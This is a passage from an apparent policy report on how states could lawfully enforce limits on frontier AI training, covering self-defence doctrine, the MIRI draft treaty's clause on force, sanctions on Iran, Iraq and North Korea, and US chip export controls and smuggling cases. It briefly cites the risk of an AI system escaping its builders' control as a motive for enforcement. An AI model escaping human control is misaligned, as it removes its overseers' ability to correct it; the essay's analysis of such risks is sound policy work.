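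States can also agree on a response before anyone is accused. When the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, it provided that the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block only that vote, so Iran's allies could not use one to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could restore chip restrictions in the same way. However, the United States and China would have to accept the arrangement in advance, knowing that either might one day be the target.

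### Self-defence before an attack

Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". This wording suggests that the attack must come first, but Terranova notes that lawyers widely accept a right to act against an imminent one. They disagree about what "imminent" means. Article 51 also requires a state acting in self-defence to report its action to the Council immediately.

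The classic test for lawful self-defence comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and seized and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain would also have to show that its force had done nothing excessive.

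In September 2002 the Bush administration's National Security Strategy argued that limiting self-defence to imminent attacks was too strict for an age of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It claimed a right to act even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. The strategy called this pre-emption, which normally means forestalling an imminent attack, but much of what it defended was prevention, which means attacking to stop a threat that may grow later.

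Few governments accepted the wider claim. A panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded in 2004 that states may act alone against imminent threats but must take more distant ones to the Security Council, and Annan endorsed this position in 2005. The ICJ has never ruled directly on imminence, but in a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo, it said that Article 51 does not permit force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits.

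Some lawyers take a middle position. In principles published in 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by several factors together, including how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do and whether the victim will have another chance to stop it. Bethlehem was writing about attacks by armed groups. Britain's Attorney General adopted the factors in 2017. Under this approach, a state need not wait until the last minute to act, but it still has to identify an attack that somebody is preparing.

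The armed-group cases matter for AI because a company or criminal network might run a hidden cluster without its host government's approval. Several states claim a right to use force on another state's territory without its consent when that state is "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group there from attacking them. Terranova traces the claim through South African raids into Zambia, Turkish operations in Iraq and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden. She wants to remove the word "unable" for AI, because the poorest countries are the least able to detect or stop misuse of the technology and would be the most exposed to foreign attack. Her worry applies even more strongly to hidden training runs, which intelligence agencies themselves struggle to find. The doctrine is also controversial, and it presupposes an armed attack by the group, which training a model is not.

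### Countermeasures and coalitions

A state may always take unfriendly but lawful steps against another, such as expelling diplomats, ending aid or stopping sales of chips that no treaty obliges it to sell. It may also take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break an obligation, such as suspending a treaty, but are lawful because they respond to an earlier breach by the other state.

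The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply and, unless the matter is urgent, offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and must not involve force. For a covert AI project, the reversibility condition would favour pausing a computing cluster over destroying its work, for example by blocking its access to software updates rather than deleting its only copy of the model weights.

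The bigger obstacle to countermeasures is that they require an earlier breach, and no treaty forbids a hidden training run. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) may offer a way round this by arguing that states already have a duty under human rights law to regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and on this argument no medical or military purpose could justify work that ended in human extinction. This is a serious argument for domestic regulation but a weaker basis for countermeasures, because human rights treaties mainly protect people under a state's own control, and because the accuser would have to show a breach before any harm had occurred. If reckless development violates the right to life, an openly run laboratory in the accusing country may also be violating it.

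States gain no legal powers by acting as a coalition. They can defend one another, but the ICJ held in 1986 that the victim of an armed attack must first declare itself a victim and ask for help. Regional organisations need Security Council authorisation for enforcement action. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without that authorisation, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". A large coalition can still make an action more politically acceptable, and its members can check one another's evidence.

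### The legal case for the Iraq war

In March 2003 the United States and Britain said that the Security Council had already authorised them to invade Iraq through three resolutions. Resolution 678 of November 1990 had authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to expel Iraqi forces and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 of April 1991 had set the terms of the ceasefire, including Iraq's disarmament. Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which the Council passed unanimously, found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms, offered it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The two governments argued that the breach had ended the ceasefire and revived the authority to use force under Resolution 678.

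Critics replied that the Council had authorised the liberation of Kuwait, which was complete, and that Iraq's ceasefire was with the UN, so only the Council could end it. They also cited the sponsors of Resolution 1441. The American ambassador told the Council on the day of the vote that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers", and the British ambassador promised no "automaticity". The text required the Council to meet and consider any further breach. The United States and Britain read this as requiring only a discussion, while France, Russia and China expected a decision. The allies then sought a second resolution but withdrew the draft when they could not get the votes.

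Earlier practice gave the allies some support. The United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq in January 1993 after the Council's president said Iraq was in material breach, and the UN Secretary-General endorsed the action. But when the Americans and British relied on the same theory for four days of bombing in December 1998, Russia and China protested strongly.

The British government's own lawyers also had doubts. On 7 March 2003 the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised that there was a "reasonable case" for relying on the old resolutions, but that getting a second resolution would be safest. Ten days later he gave Parliament a short answer that expressed no doubt. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she believed the war was unlawful. Annan called it illegal in 2004. The Iraq Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, but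 it found the way the government had decided the question "far from satisfactory".

According to Goldsmith's advice, Britain held that the Security Council had to determine whether Iraq was in breach, while the United States treated the breach as an objective fact that each state could judge for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other government that shared the American view. Any AI agreement would also have to settle this question, and a resolution that demanded disclosure and threatened unspecified consequences would reopen the dispute. It would be safer to state who decides that a breach has occurred and whether an authorisation to use force expires, but Resolution 1441 might not have passed unanimously with clearer wording.

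### How states reacted to strikes on nuclear sites

Other attacks on suspected weapons programmes did not claim a Council mandate. The table compares the legal reactions to three of them.

| Attack | Legal justification | Security Council | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Self-defence against a future nuclear threat | Unanimously condemned a "clear violation" of the Charter, without sanctions | The General Assembly called it aggression |
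| Israel on a reactor site in Syria, September 2007 | None at the time; Israel acknowledged the attack only in 2018 | Took no action | Few states protested |
| Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Israel cited an imminent, existential threat and an existing conflict; the United States cited the collective defence of Israel | Held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution | Russia, China and many Arab states condemned the attacks; the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself |

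Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor is the clearest case. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the reactor was under IAEA inspection. Even the United States, Israel's ally, voted to condemn the strike. Its ambassador explained that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means, which left open whether a strike might have been lawful as a last resort.

Other states' near-silence after Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 is poor evidence that they accepted a legal rule allowing such strikes. A practice changes customary law only when states follow it believing that the law allows it. Israel offered no legal argument that others could accept or reject, and Syria, which denied having a reactor, had little wish for an investigation.

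In 2025 governments did hear a legal argument, and they disagreed about it. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, shared the aim of keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon but said the American strikes had no legal basis. The Security Council's failure to adopt a resolution doesn't show approval either, because the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. These cases show at most that a state with powerful allies may escape punishment for such an attack, and they do not establish a right to make one.

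The dispute sharpened in early 2026, when an American and Israeli strike killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In a dispatch reproduced in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua condemned the attackers for bypassing the Security Council. It warned that if other states tacitly accepted this, any country in a dispute with a stronger one could face the same threat. China therefore seems unlikely to support any rule based on the strikes on Iran, though a news dispatch is not a formal legal opinion.

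### What Article XII of the MIRI draft would allow

The MIRI draft treaty would authorize any member to take protective action against a state or private group that is developing superintelligence. Its Article XII invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". Lawyers would usually call these actions preventive, because they don't require an imminent attack.

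A member could act on "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out forbidden work or "imminently intends" to do so. The draft does not define credible evidence, and the acting state would judge it alone. This standard is well below the "fully conclusive" proof that the ICJ has required for the gravest charges. In the law of self-defence, imminence refers to an attack, but here "imminently" refers to the start of development. The other parties could cite an agreed text against a member that had broken the rules, but the clause is harder to apply to a non-member, because it covers activities "in violation of" articles that the non-member never accepted.

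Protective action is meant to be a last resort. Members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but they may skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Scher and colleagues justify the whole article by the speed of the threat, so an acting state could describe almost any case as time-sensitive. They set short deadlines for answering accusations, hoping that members would wait for a ruling. A stricter version could let a member skip the earlier steps only with evidence that the run would finish within the five days allowed for an explanation.

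The action must also be necessary and proportionate to preventing the forbidden work. Proportionality gives little guidance to a government that believes the alternative is human extinction. The draft's limits on the action's purpose are more useful. They rule out annexation, permanent occupation, regime change and the seizure of resources. The draft's rule on civilians is weaker than the law of war. Members would minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", while the law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires. That law also protects civilian objects. A data centre that trained a commercial model and contributed nothing to military action might not be a lawful target, even in an otherwise lawful war.

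The acting state would have to publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security allowed, explaining its purpose, naming the activities and assets it was targeting, and saying when it would stop (the draft has separate conditions for ending the action). This goes further than Article 51, which requires only a report to the Security Council. The state would not have to publish its evidence, though, so other governments could check whether it had kept to its stated aim but not whether the target had a project.

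The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. If it found an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could impose extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action in return. But the consensus rule would let the United States and China each block a finding against itself. An earlier version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, required the Council to report its reviews to a conference of all the parties, but the later draft drops that duty. Only parties may raise a complaint, so a non-member whose data centre had been destroyed would have no standing to ask for a review.

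### Whether a treaty can grant permission in advance

Under Article XII, members would also agree in advance not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, a provocation or a reason for using force, and not to answer it with sanctions. States can validly promise not to impose sanctions. They can also consent to force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

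Such consent has limits. Charter obligations override those in other treaties, and a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. The International Law Commission lists the ban on aggression as one such norm. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects on the day of the attack. An agreement between two members also could not stop the Security Council from finding that an attack was aggression. The waiver would work best as a political promise that makes retaliation for a limited strike less likely. That promise would be hardest to keep if the target were a nuclear-armed member.

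Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a non-member state without its consent. A state acting against a non-member would need the Security Council's authority or a real case of self-defence. One reader made a similar objection in the online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article in which the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. The reader knew of no treaty that permitted force against a non-signatory that had attacked nobody, and rejected the Osirak raid as a precedent because it was unlawful.

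According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban against non-members themselves, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against them. A member that helped with an unlawful attack would risk sharing responsibility for it. A state that left the agreement would also remain a target. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its withdrawal from the NPT as a precedent, but the Security Council ordered those sanctions, and they did not involve force.

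### The case for making the threat explicit

Similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues want to state it openly because they think the agreement depends on deterrence. A government that sees superintelligence as a prize rather than a danger may not be moved by warnings about extinction, but it can understand a threat to destroy its data centre. Stating the threat also lets the agreement set limits on the use of force. If states are likely to attack anyway once they are afraid enough, rules on the purpose, publicity and review of attacks are better than none.

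That reasoning is sensible between members, but it is legally weak because Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ said that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be. A standing threat against non-members for training models that no law forbids them to train would probably be unlawful by that standard.

The draft's historical precedents do not fill the gap. They include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. The Security Council clearly authorized only the sanctions. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the drafters claimed only that such precedents show the treaty's measures are not wholly new. The list is fair evidence of what governments are willing to do, but China would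 have to co-sponsor an article whose precedents include a campaign it condemned.

### Whether a hidden training run is imminent

A hidden training run does not justify force under the plain words of Article 51 because no armed attack has occurred. Force would also fail the *Caroline* test, which requires a threat that leaves no time to deliberate and no other means of response. By the earlier calculation, even 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is enough time for both. The same chips would pass the MIRI ceiling within hours, but runs small enough to finish that quickly are the least likely to be dangerous.

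A lawyer for the attacking state would have a stronger argument under Bethlehem's factors. The possible harm is enormous, and the weeks before a training run ends may be the last opportunity to act, because the owner can copy the finished weights elsewhere. The argument would be strongest if the state also had evidence that the rival planned to use the model in an attack, such as orders to disable a power grid on a given date. The imminent attack would then justify the response, and the training run would matter as preparation for it.

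The danger that most concerns MIRI, that a system will escape its builders' control, is even harder to treat as an armed attack because it would be an accident. The closer legal category is necessity, which can excuse a breach when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Expert opinion on AI falls far short of that certainty. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of human extinction at around 10%, and that in a 2023 survey 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means most put the chance lower. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so at best it might cover a non-forcible step such as breaking a trade agreement to cut off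 chips.

Someone convinced that extinction is near will find it absurd for the law to forbid the only response that could prevent it. The ICJ considered a related question in 1996 and could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. But self-defence presupposes an attack, and the law has no settled answer for a catastrophe that a peaceful government might cause by mistake. A state that wanted to act on that fear would have to persuade the Security Council, or break the law openly and ask others to accept its reasons afterwards.

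### What would make enforcement legitimate

An action's legality does not determine whether it looks fair or wins wide support, so governments also have to consider legitimacy, meaning whether others have good reason to accept the action. Annan's 2004 panel proposed five tests for the Security Council to apply before authorising force: whether the threat is serious, the purpose is proper, other options have failed, the means are proportionate, and action would probably do less harm than inaction. Article XII has some equivalent of the first four but does not directly include the last, so a strike could satisfy every clause of the draft and still be likely to start a larger war.

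Equal rules matter most when the enforcers are also the leading developers. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the rest renounce them. The MIRI draft is more equal because its ceiling on new training also applies to the United States and China. Yet both countries would keep using the powerful models they already have. They would also control the rules, since an amendment would take effect once the Executive Council agreed to it, without ratification by the other members, who could only make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

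States that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to some AI chips as well as influence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would allow only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, for the safety of "all life on Earth". A government in Brazil or India could reasonably suspect that the two leading states were protecting a monopoly. The draft's answer is that a party gives up the same forbidden work as the leading states and keeps its access to supervised AI. That would be more convincing if other countries had seats on the Council from the start and a guaranteed share of the permitted computing power.

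A broader institution might help. A writer on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for a dedicated AI body modeled on the IAEA and notes that in July 2025 China became the first major power to propose an international AI institution. A larger body would decide more slowly, so one compromise would be to let the MIRI draft's small council order inspections and temporary chip restrictions within days but require a wider vote for anything harsher.

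Evidence that others can check would do the most to distinguish enforcement from rivalry. An accuser should also take its case to an independent panel, consult states that might suffer from retaliation, and admit inspectors to its own comparable sites. If the American government wanted to disable a Chinese cluster but refused any foreign inspection of OpenAI or Anthropic, few neutral states would believe that safety was its main motive.

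### What international lawyers proposed in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Soon afterwards, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), published on Just Security, called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to such warnings. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, had already helped develop a way to clarify the law without waiting for a treaty through the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group has issued statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 experts signed each statement, and the group plans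 to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. A similar statement could say when a hidden AI project breaches existing duties. It would not bind governments, but it would make inventing a legal standard in the middle of a crisis harder for them.

Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. This depends on how each government weighs the risk of catastrophe against the gain from racing. Suppose a state that races while its rival holds back gains an advantage worth G, but runs a probability p of a catastrophe with a loss of L. It does better to hold back too if p × L is greater than G. At a risk of 10%, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain, and extinction easily meets that condition.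 A government that puts the risk at one in 100,000 and expects lasting dominance might choose to race.

Even a government that accepts the higher figure may race if it thinks its rival is doing so in secret, because by holding back it would lose the lead and might not prevent the catastrophe. Each government therefore needs proof that the other is holding back. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that they can verify, report and have independently audited. Such rules would also fill a gap in the law of countermeasures. If both governments had accepted a duty to report large training runs, concealing one would itself be a breach, and the other government could respond without having to prove that the model was a weapon or that an attack was near.

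## Sanctions, chip denial and interdiction

Economic pressure on a suspected state may make a weapons project so costly to the whole country that its leaders abandon it, or may deprive the project of parts the state cannot make itself. The accusers can also bargain by offering to lift the pressure. Some tools affect the project much sooner than others.

| Tool | Intended effect | Time before the project feels it |
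|---|---|---|
| Oil, trade and banking sanctions | Raise the cost and create something to trade | Usually years |
| Refusing to sell chips or chipmaking machines | Starve the project of inputs | At once for new deliveries; years for chips already installed |
| Cutting off rented computing power | Starve the project of inputs | Hours, if the data centre's owner cooperates |
| Interdiction (stopping goods in transit) | Keep one shipment from arriving | Days, if someone knows which ship or aircraft to stop |

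### Iran's economy and Iran's centrifuges

The Security Council's first sanctions on Iran, in December 2006, banned trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of people and companies in the programme. Resolutions in 2007 and 2008 stopped Iranian arms exports and added travel bans. In June 2010 the Council banned sales of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons to Iran and urged states to inspect suspicious cargo.

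American and European measures caused the severe economic damage to Iran. In December 2011 the United States passed a law threatening to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they did major business with Iran's central bank, which handled the country's oil income. In March 2012 SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, disconnected many Iranian banks. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil that July.

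The table shows the effect on the economy alongside the progress of enrichment. Centrifuges are spinning machines that enrich uranium, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched.

| Period | Main pressure | Economy | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | UN sanctions | Kept growing, helped by high oil prices | From a few hundred centrifuges to about 8,000; 20% enrichment from 2010 |
| 2012–2013 | American and European oil and banking measures | Oil exports fell by about half; output shrank by roughly 7% in 2012 | About 19,000 centrifuges installed by late 2013 |
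| 2016 to May 2018 | Most sanctions lifted | Grew by more than 10% in 2016 | Capped at 3.67%, with a stock of at most 300 kg |
| May 2018 to June 2025 | American sanctions restored | Oil exports fell by about four fifths, then partly recovered through sales to China | 60% enrichment from 2021; about 440 kg at that level by June 2025 |

Iran more than doubled its centrifuges in the two years when its economy suffered most. Sanctions seem to have increased its willingness to negotiate rather than limited its enrichment capacity. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to ease the country's isolation, and Iran accepted an interim agreement in November. But the United States had also compromised. Western governments had long insisted that Iran stop enriching, and the 2015 deal let it continue within limits. Nobody can tell from one case whether Iran would have accepted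 the older terms after a few more years of sanctions, but it kept adding centrifuges while sanctions were in place.

Under the deal Iran kept about 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, gave up most of its stock and accepted closer inspection. American officials estimated that its breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. When President Trump left the deal in May 2018, the US government demanded an end to enrichment and large changes in Iran's foreign policy. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them in steps. The 440 kg it held by June 2025 would have been enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Renewed sanctions had badly hurt the economy, but Iran had little reason to expect that new concessions would bring lasting relief.

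By withdrawing, the United States also lost its right to enforce the deal. In 2020 it tried to bring back the UN sanctions, but 13 of the Council's 15 members held that a state outside the agreement could not do so. Britain, France and Germany could still do so until 18 October 2025, when the provision for restoring sanctions was due to expire. They invoked it that August. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay each won only four of the nine votes needed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. They include an arms embargo and a demand that Iran suspend enrichment, but do not ban purchases of Iranian oil. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment sites three months before the sanctions returned, so nobody can separate the later effect of the sanctions from that of the bombing.

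### Iraqi civilians and North Korean smugglers

Broad sanctions can seriously harm people who have no say in a weapons programme. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. The ban exempted medicine, and food in humanitarian emergencies, but Iraq had imported most of its food and could no longer sell oil to pay for it. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil for supplies under supervision, delivered its first food only in March 1997. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Baghdad resigned in protest at the embargo.

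The number of deaths is uncertain. A UNICEF survey in 1999 found that child mortality in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled, which led to a widely repeated estimate of 500,000 extra deaths. Surveys after 2003 found no such jump, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier figures. But incomes did fall and there were shortages, and Saddam's government still collected about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges under the UN programme.

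The embargo helped keep Iraq disarmed by limiting the money and equipment available for new weapons, but it was much less effective at getting Iraq to cooperate. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said she disagreed that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Saddam therefore had less to gain from proving that he had disarmed.

North Korea has survived even tighter restrictions. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned its main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. Its recorded exports fell by almost 90% in 2018. Yet it had carried out five more nuclear tests since the first sanctions in 2006, and it kept building missiles. Its ships transferred oil and coal at sea to avoid ports. Hacking became a large source of income, and UN experts investigated suspected thefts between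 2017 and 2023 worth about $3 billion.

Those experts lost their mandate on 30 April 2024, after Russia's veto. In October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. In its first report, in May 2025, the team reported that Russia had sent North Korea more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, at least twice the annual limit. The new team can publish such evidence faster than a UN panel that included Russian and Chinese experts. But it does not report to the Security Council, and governments that distrust its members can more easily dismiss its findings.

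### Stopping a shipment at sea

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying 15 Scud missiles from North Korea under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship go because Yemen had bought the missiles and no law allowed the United States to confiscate them. Five months later President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. More than 100 states, though not China, have since joined it and promised to stop shipments of WMD, missiles and related materials where national and international law allow.

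The initiative creates no new right to board ships. Governments have much more power in their own ports than on the high seas, where normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. Other navies may board the ship without that state's consent in a few cases, such as piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality, but carrying weapons is not one of them. The United States has therefore signed boarding agreements with states such as Liberia and Panama, which register many of the world's merchant ships. Under the Liberian agreement, it may board a suspect ship if Liberia does not answer its request within two hours.

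States can avoid the problem if the shipowner cooperates. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, agreed to divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts.

AI chips fall outside the initiative unless they are meant for a WMD programme, and they are easier to move than missiles. A packed server with eight H100s weighs about 170 kg, so 10,000 chips shipped in these servers would weigh about 210 tonnes, or about two loads for a large cargo plane. Customs officers would have to find the servers at an airport on the way, since nobody can board an aircraft in flight. To search every ship bound for China, a coalition would need a blockade, which the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression lists as an example.

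### Why chips are a narrow supply point

AI chips are easier to restrict where they are made than to intercept at sea. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a coalition that controlled these stages could track every new chip, presume that any transfer outside the agreement is forbidden, and halt production at any factory it could not track.

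Refusing to sell a chip has a limited effect because buyers replace chips after a few years, while a chipmaking machine can produce chips for much longer. Governments that expect a rival to turn hostile therefore have more reason to withhold the machines, even if they keep selling chips. They have to start withholding the machines years before anyone suspects a particular project.

### What American controls have and have not stopped

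The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but its policy has shifted. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the system, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had also been considering other ways to loosen controls. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

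Chinese companies could not import the best chips but could legally rent them in other countries, a gap the November rule closes. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre that offers more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other states under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s at just under 16,000 units each. A cluster of that size could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days but would need a century to reach 10^27.

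Exporters also need licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Like the threat to foreign banks that dealt with Iran, this makes a third country choose between doing business with the target and doing business with the United States.

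Renting computing power abroad had become important to China. Three weeks before the rule, the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) reported a forecast that the amount rented would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The AI company Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to press reports collected in Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026).

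The rule makes enforcement harder in one respect. A foreign company that rents out chips can see how much power a customer uses and switch the chips off within hours, but it loses that control when Chinese companies move their work to chips at home. A secret weapons project would probably never have rented chips abroad, though, so this control mattered mainly for commercial models.

Criminal cases show how smugglers get around the older controls. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares four American cases in which prosecutors have charged 11 people since November 2025 over chips and servers worth about $974 million. In each case, they describe a front company that bought the hardware, false papers that hid the real buyer, and a route, usually through Southeast Asia. One Florida company was registered as a real estate business, and a Texas company labelled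 its chips "adapter modules".

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to divert servers worth $2.5 billion. Dennis estimates that $510 million worth of those servers went on to China. One of the defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

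The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and the charges came almost two and a half years later, in March 2026. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips. If all of them were B200s, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four months. Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but they come too late to stop the buyer's training run.

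### How far China can supply itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the main alternative to Nvidia. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye inferred Horinger's power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then matched it to Huawei's chip sales.

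Export controls explain much of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. It has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

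This is strong evidence that denial can hold back a whole industry, but a covert project needs only a small part of its output. A state that took 11% of Huawei's 2026 output, about six weeks of production, would have 100,000 H100-equivalents. If Horinger used its chips as efficiently as Nvidia's customers use theirs, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 36 days and a 10^27 FLOP run in about a year. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

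Chinese developers are also learning to work with these chips. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' questions is easier than training, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training too. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

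Chip denial has a side effect that helps detection: a hidden cluster of Huawei chips would need more power and cooling than an equally capable Nvidia cluster, giving satellites a better chance of finding it. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Horinger has about 170 megawatts of power capacity in operation, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 in a cluster of real H100s. Construction also takes time. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025.

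### Sanctions take years and training runs take months

Almost seven years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the interim agreement. Even counted from the American banking law of December 2011, the pressure took 23 months to produce a deal. By the earlier training-time calculation, 100,000 H100s could complete 24 consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Sanctions imposed after a state has filled its data centre are therefore very unlikely to stop a run in progress. They could still reduce what the state gains from that run, because without new chips the state would struggle to train a successor or run many copies of the model.

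Supporters of export controls can reply that denial should come first, before there is a project to punish. If denial cut a rival's stock from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000, its breakout time for a run of 10^27 FLOP would rise from 290 days to about eight years, long enough for inspections, and perhaps even sanctions, to take effect. Denial would add much less time under a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's.

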